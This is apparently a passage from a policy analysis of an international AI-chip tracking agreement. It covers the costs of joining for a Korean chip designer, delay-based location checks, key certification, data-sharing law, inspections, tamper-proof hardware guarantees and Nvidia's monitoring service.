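Unlike American money, a subsidy from South Korea's own budget would leave the country's threshold at 12.5%, because Korean taxpayers would pay the $10 million instead of FuriosaAI. It could still be politically useful, because the designers bear the cost of joining while other exporters get most of the benefit.

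Joining would not remove all the risk, since Washington might still raise tariffs for some other reason. Suppose the chance of losing the trade is 30% outside the agreement and 20% inside it. Joining then avoids an expected loss of only $40 million, which is less than its cost. To be worth its cost, joining would have to lower the chance of losing the trade by more than 12.5 percentage points.

The $40 million in lost sales is probably too high for now. At $10,000 a chip, it would equal FuriosaAI's entire first batch. The $400 million is modest, because raising tariffs from 15% to 25% would add that much in duties on only $4 billion of goods. Importers and customers would pay some of the duties, but South Korea exported more than $120 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. With more realistic figures, joining could therefore be the better choice even if the risk were small, provided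 that Washington did link tariffs to tracking.

### The free-rider problem

The table's last row compares Korean sales after joining with Korean sales today. But if all its rivals had joined, South Korea might do better than today by staying out, because buyers who wanted untracked chips would come to its designers. Suppose staying out would bring in another $60 million of sales. By joining, South Korea would give up those sales and lose the original $10 million, for a full cost of $80 million including compliance. The threshold would rise to 20%.

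The agreement faces a free-rider problem. Every member benefits if fewer chips reach China's military, but a country that stays out can share that benefit while its own designers sell to the buyers that members have lost. As more countries join, each remaining country has more to gain by staying out. If several governments reason this way, the agreement may never start.

The problem is smaller because TSMC and Samsung make nearly every advanced accelerator outside China, so a designer in a country that stayed out would still need one of them. If both refused to make covered chips for designers who had not accepted the common duty, the extra $60 million would disappear and the threshold would fall back to 5%. Limited supply also protects the members, because a designer outside the agreement could not quickly get enough foundry capacity and memory to serve every buyer who disliked tracking.

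Countries with large markets could also press designers to follow the common rules. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in 2025, according to Epoch AI data that Gomes cites. If it allowed sales only by designers that secured all their exported chips, an ambitious start-up would have to think carefully before staying outside the rules. The pressure would be weaker on the Korean designer because it has no American customers, although its investors would presumably want it to find some.

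These replies work less well against a member that joins and then does little. Such a member would keep its tariff relief and foundry access while its officials ignored chips that had stopped responding. TSMC and Samsung also cannot stop a buyer that needs only a few thousand accelerators from turning to Huawei.

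## Running the checks across borders

To spot a partner that is doing too little, members of a chip-tracking agreement need evidence about chips they did not design, in countries where they have no authority. They therefore have to share servers, keys and records. Suppose the United States, South Korea, Japan and the UK have adopted the minimal agreement, and the Korean designer has chosen location verification.

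### How delay limits distance

A location check has four steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted machine at a known place, sends the accelerator a challenge, a new random number.
2. The accelerator signs the number with its own secret key and sends back the reply.
3. The server uses the signature to confirm which chip replied. Nobody can reuse an old reply, because the number is different each time.
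4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

No signal travels faster than light, so the chip cannot be further away than this:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond through empty space and about 200 kilometres through optical fibre. If the reply arrives after one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, or about 100 kilometres if the signal went through fibre. A regulator who wants a limit that holds for any network should use 150 kilometres. In practice the limit is looser, because network equipment and signing take time. If the chip needs an extra millisecond to sign, the limit grows by 150 kilometres.

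For the sale to Japan, a reply to a Tokyo server within four milliseconds would put the chip at most 600 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is more than 1,000 kilometres from Tokyo, so the chip could not be in China. The same delay from a Seoul server would not rule out China, because the Chinese coast is under 400 kilometres away. The check would need a reply within about two milliseconds, or a second server further south. No delay check could reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

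Published accuracy figures vary. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the Chip Security Act, puts median accuracy at about 60 miles (97 kilometres) and calls this enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That claim is too generous for neighbours like Singapore and Malaysia. CSET puts the best case at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In a test on a cloud machine, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used delay timings to rule out nine of 11 false data-centre locations around the world.

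A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. Congestion can delay a reply even from the next building, so a long delay does not show that the chip has moved. But deliberately slowing the replies would widen the range of possible locations, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* suggests that a suspiciously wide range could itself alert regulators.

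The check does not show who is using the chip or for what. IAPS warns that it would also miss diversion during shipping or storage, because it works only when the chip is running and connected. A deadline for each chip's first reply, such as 60 days after shipment, would narrow that gap.

The method also depends on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead. In small tests, they re-identified up to 100% of chips, but that result may not hold for millions of chips.

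### Who runs the servers

IAPS expects chip companies to run the landmark servers. It estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the server network between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. An earlier IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million, presumably with far fewer servers. Fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers, and operators could rent them from cloud companies.

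Even the cheapest network in the newer estimate would cost FuriosaAI $625 a year for each chip in its first batch, so small designers would do better to share a network. But each government would then depend partly on servers that others controlled.

A faulty or dishonest server can do more harm by reporting a delay that is too short than one that is too long. A delay that is too short could make a chip in another country appear to be where it was declared, while one that is too long only widens the area where the chip might be. Members should therefore accept a location only if measurements from servers controlled by two different governments support it. Comparing measurements can also reveal honest mistakes. In the cloud test, one of 169 measuring points returned a physically impossible result because its operator had registered it in the wrong place, and the researchers found the error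 by comparing that result with the others.

### Who certifies the keys

A landmark server also has to verify that a signature comes from a real Korean accelerator, not a computer imitating one. During production, someone has to record the public key that matches each chip's secret key and issue a certificate for it. Whoever does this could also certify a chip that does not exist, so the other members need a way to check that each certificate belongs to a real chip.

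Nvidia certifies its own chips, and a government that checks them through an outside service may still be trusting Nvidia. Intel's Trust Authority, for example, forwards evidence from Nvidia's GPUs to Nvidia's verification service and passes on the answer.

The Korean designer could certify its own chips in the same way, as long as it published every certificate in a log that all members could read. Members could then compare the log with TSMC's production reports. If TSMC had packaged 4,000 accelerators and the log contained 4,100 certificates, the designer would have to explain the extra 100 certificates.

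The key that signs firmware updates should be handled separately, because its holder could change what the chip does or stop it from working. The designer should keep this key. A location check does not require any government to have it, and foreign buyers would have good reason to worry if one did.

### Who sees the results

For a routine check, other governments need only the chip's number, the date and whether the chip was in a permitted area, not the customer's name or the building's address. Huizenga's June text of the Chip Security Act goes much further and would let Commerce record the location and current user of every covered chip.

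Data-protection law may apply to some of these records, even though most concern machines. Under its terms for a research version of its checking service, Nvidia collects the customer's IP address and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. EU law can treat an IP address as personal data if someone could link it to a person. A data centre's IP address may identify only a company, but an inspection report that names employees contains personal data.

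The EU's General Data Protection Regulation recognises a foreign authority's order for personal data only if an international agreement supports it, although a company may have other legal grounds for sending the data. The minimal agreement might not qualify, because it is a political commitment. The EU's Data Act also requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data where that would conflict with European law. If France joined the agreement, its lawyers would probably want a binding annex on data.

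Localisation laws, which keep certain data inside a country, could cause more trouble outside the group. China forbids organisations from giving data stored there to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If BIS licensed a sale to China on condition that the chips reported their location, the buyer might need the Chinese government's approval to comply.

The simplest solution is to keep detailed records in the country where the chips are and send only the short result of each check abroad. A foreign government could ask for more when investigating a particular chip or buyer. This would not satisfy every law, but it would leave far fewer points to dispute.

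### Who investigates a missing chip

Most chips that do not respond to a check will probably be switched off, broken or disconnected. IAPS cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a buyer with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If it reported 500 failures in a year, investigators should ask to see the broken chips.

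IAPS recommends using cheap checks first and saving visits for high-risk sales and suspicious results. The Korean designer could give its Japanese customer a week to explain the silence, then ask for a live video tour of the machines. If the tour left doubts, Japanese officials would inspect the site at Korea's request. Only Japan could compel the customer to admit inspectors, but Korea would decide whether the designer had to suspend further sales. In the Emirates, the designer would have to rely on the inspection rights in its contract.

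Inspectors can also be fooled. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of using non-working replicas to hide the shipment of real servers to China. IAPS recommends checking that the equipment works. A signed reply from a running chip would be better evidence than a serial number on a label.

As an alternative to visits, IAPS suggests picking chips at random and asking their owners to send them in within 24 to 48 hours. Its proposal uses American embassies and trade offices, but for Korean accelerators in Japan, a Japanese government laboratory would be more acceptable.

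### Three ways to organise the reports

| | Reports to BIS | Reports to the home government, with sharing | A joint body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the details of a Korean chip in Japan | BIS | Korea's trade ministry | The body's own staff |
| What other members see | What BIS chooses to share | Totals and failed checks, with details on request | The same results at the same time |
| Main reason for distrust | The US might use customer data for other purposes | Korea might protect its own companies | A member might block an investigation or leak data |
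| Time needed to start | Shortest | Until members agree on a common format | Longest |

Sending everything to BIS would be quickest, because the US rule might already require some of the reports. But Korean companies would be giving a foreign government a list of their customers, and the Korean government could not easily check whether the US used it only to find diverted chips. BIS might also struggle to use the information. The administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but IAPS expects that this would still leave it short of resources.

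Having designers report to their home government suits the minimal agreement better. The Korean designer would report to Seoul, and Seoul would share totals and failures with the other governments. Korean officials might hide a domestic company's problems. That would be difficult if TSMC supplied the production figures, Japan ran some of the servers and Japanese inspectors visited the Japanese customers, because a false report would have to match records outside Korea's control.

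A joint body would prevent any single government from controlling the evidence, but it would need staff, money and a rule for opening an investigation when a member objected. Four friendly governments probably don't need a full inspectorate, but they could set up a small technical office to run the servers and the certificate log.

### Hardware for governments that do not trust each other

States that trust each other less might want the chip itself to provide the guarantee. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) puts the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the accelerator and the outside world. Petrie and colleagues propose that the enclosure erase the secret keys if anyone tries to open it. The guarantee processor could prove a claim about the chip without revealing the details behind it. It could also enforce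 rules, and anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to change them.

The obvious worry is that whoever designs the guarantee processor might hide a backdoor in it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider several ways to deal with this:

- **Review an existing design.** This is the quickest, but commercial security features are often tied to one company's other parts, and their makers did not build them to resist governments.
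- **Design a new one together.** Each country's engineers would have to justify every choice to the others, which makes a hidden weakness harder to introduce.
- **Use two processors.** Each of two rival blocs makes one, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A country outside both blocs could trust it as long as the blocs did not collude. Both sides would still need to trust the enclosure, perhaps by putting one bloc's inside the other's.

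Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplicating parts might raise the security overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which they consider tolerable.

Even a trusted design could go wrong in the factory. Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international body, its member states or both to oversee production and test random samples. The chance that a sample includes at least one compromised device is:

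1 − (1 − share tested)^(number compromised)

If inspectors test one device in 1,000 and 1,000 devices are compromised, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised device. With only 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10%. To raise it to 95%, they would have to test about 3% of all devices, or 120 chips from FuriosaAI's first batch. Thorough testing can destroy a chip, so small designers would lose a larger share of their output.

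FlexHEGs would be more than allies need for tracking chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that adding location checks to a working flexHEG would probably take less than a year, but that a strong flexHEG might make them unnecessary, because states could govern the chip remotely wherever it was. Many buyers fear this kind of remote control. Ansari also finds that the hardware most useful for verifying treaties is the least mature, and argues for a lower standard in which the system, like international nuclear inspections, should reveal tampering but need not make it impossible.

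The four members could still borrow the open designs, shared review and production sampling without adopting the power to shut chips off. China would probably demand stronger guarantees if it ever joined.

### What Nvidia has deployed

In December 2025, Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence, an optional monitoring service for data-centre operators. The operator installs a small open-source program on its servers, and that program sends information about each GPU's health and use to Nvidia's cloud. The program can read data but cannot change the server's settings. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia could not use it to switch off a smuggled chip.

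For the identity check, the GPU produces signed evidence about its firmware, and an Nvidia service compares the evidence with the expected values. Nvidia runs this check daily or on request. The check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but it cannot confirm their identity this way.

Nvidia's technical introduction to the service describes the identity check in detail but not a delay-based location check. IAPS reports that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing one that uses Nvidia's own servers and will start with Blackwell chips. Transformer notes that others have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

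Nvidia has a new rule requiring foreign AI cloud specialists to use Fleet Intelligence, but Voltgrid News points out that it has no start date yet. The rule does not cover other foreign buyers, such as universities and telecoms companies. Nvidia also says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that products are where they should be.

Nvidia certifies the keys, runs the checking service and receives the results. Its customers can use the results in BIS audits. This is close to the first arrangement in the table, with a private American company as the intermediary. Allied governments that want a different arrangement for their own designers would benefit from agreeing on one before Nvidia's becomes the standard.

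To compare chips from Rebellions, FuriosaAI or Graphcore with Nvidia's, a regulator would need to know whether each chip has its own protected key, whether the firmware can sign a challenge and who would run the servers. Ordinary monitoring software would not be enough if it only relayed what the customer's computer reported.

### Signs that the regime is failing

Chips that stop reporting are the most visible warning, but who owns them and when they stop matter more than how many there are. If 40 accelerators stop reporting across 20 customers, the cause is probably ordinary faults, but if all 40 belong to one buyer and stop in the same week, someone should visit. Members should also track how long each government takes to follow up, since a slow response may be the first sign that the government has lost interest.

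Members could exchange lists of approved and refused sales every quarter to spot looser licensing. If Japan refused a buyer and Korea approved a similar order a month later, Korea should explain why. A run of such cases would suggest that a member was competing for business by checking less.

The members should also watch for designers that move their headquarters or their dealings with the foundry to a non-member country. US law would probably still apply to their chips, but their former home government might no longer receive the reports.

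Stock records can reveal problems that individual checks miss:

unexplained chips = chips packaged − chips verified in use − chips in storage or transit − chips returned or scrapped

Suppose TSMC has packaged 4,000 accelerators for the Korean designer. Of these, 3,400 respond to their checks, inspectors have confirmed 450 in warehouses, and the designer has 30 broken ones. That leaves 120, or 3%, unexplained. The designer would miss the agreement's 98% target even if every customer said nothing was wrong.

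This sum works only for chips that members have counted from the start. The number already in use is much less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. Of these, about 1.1 million were attributed to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Members would need to ask data centres to declare their existing chips, then track whether the number of unexplained chips grew.

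Perfect results from declared chips can also be misleading. IAPS points out that nuclear inspectors in the 1980s concentrated on the facilities they knew about and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. They later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. Chip inspectors would also need to look at customs data, electricity use and tips from employees, because a hidden data centre will not appear in the records of chips that respond to checks.
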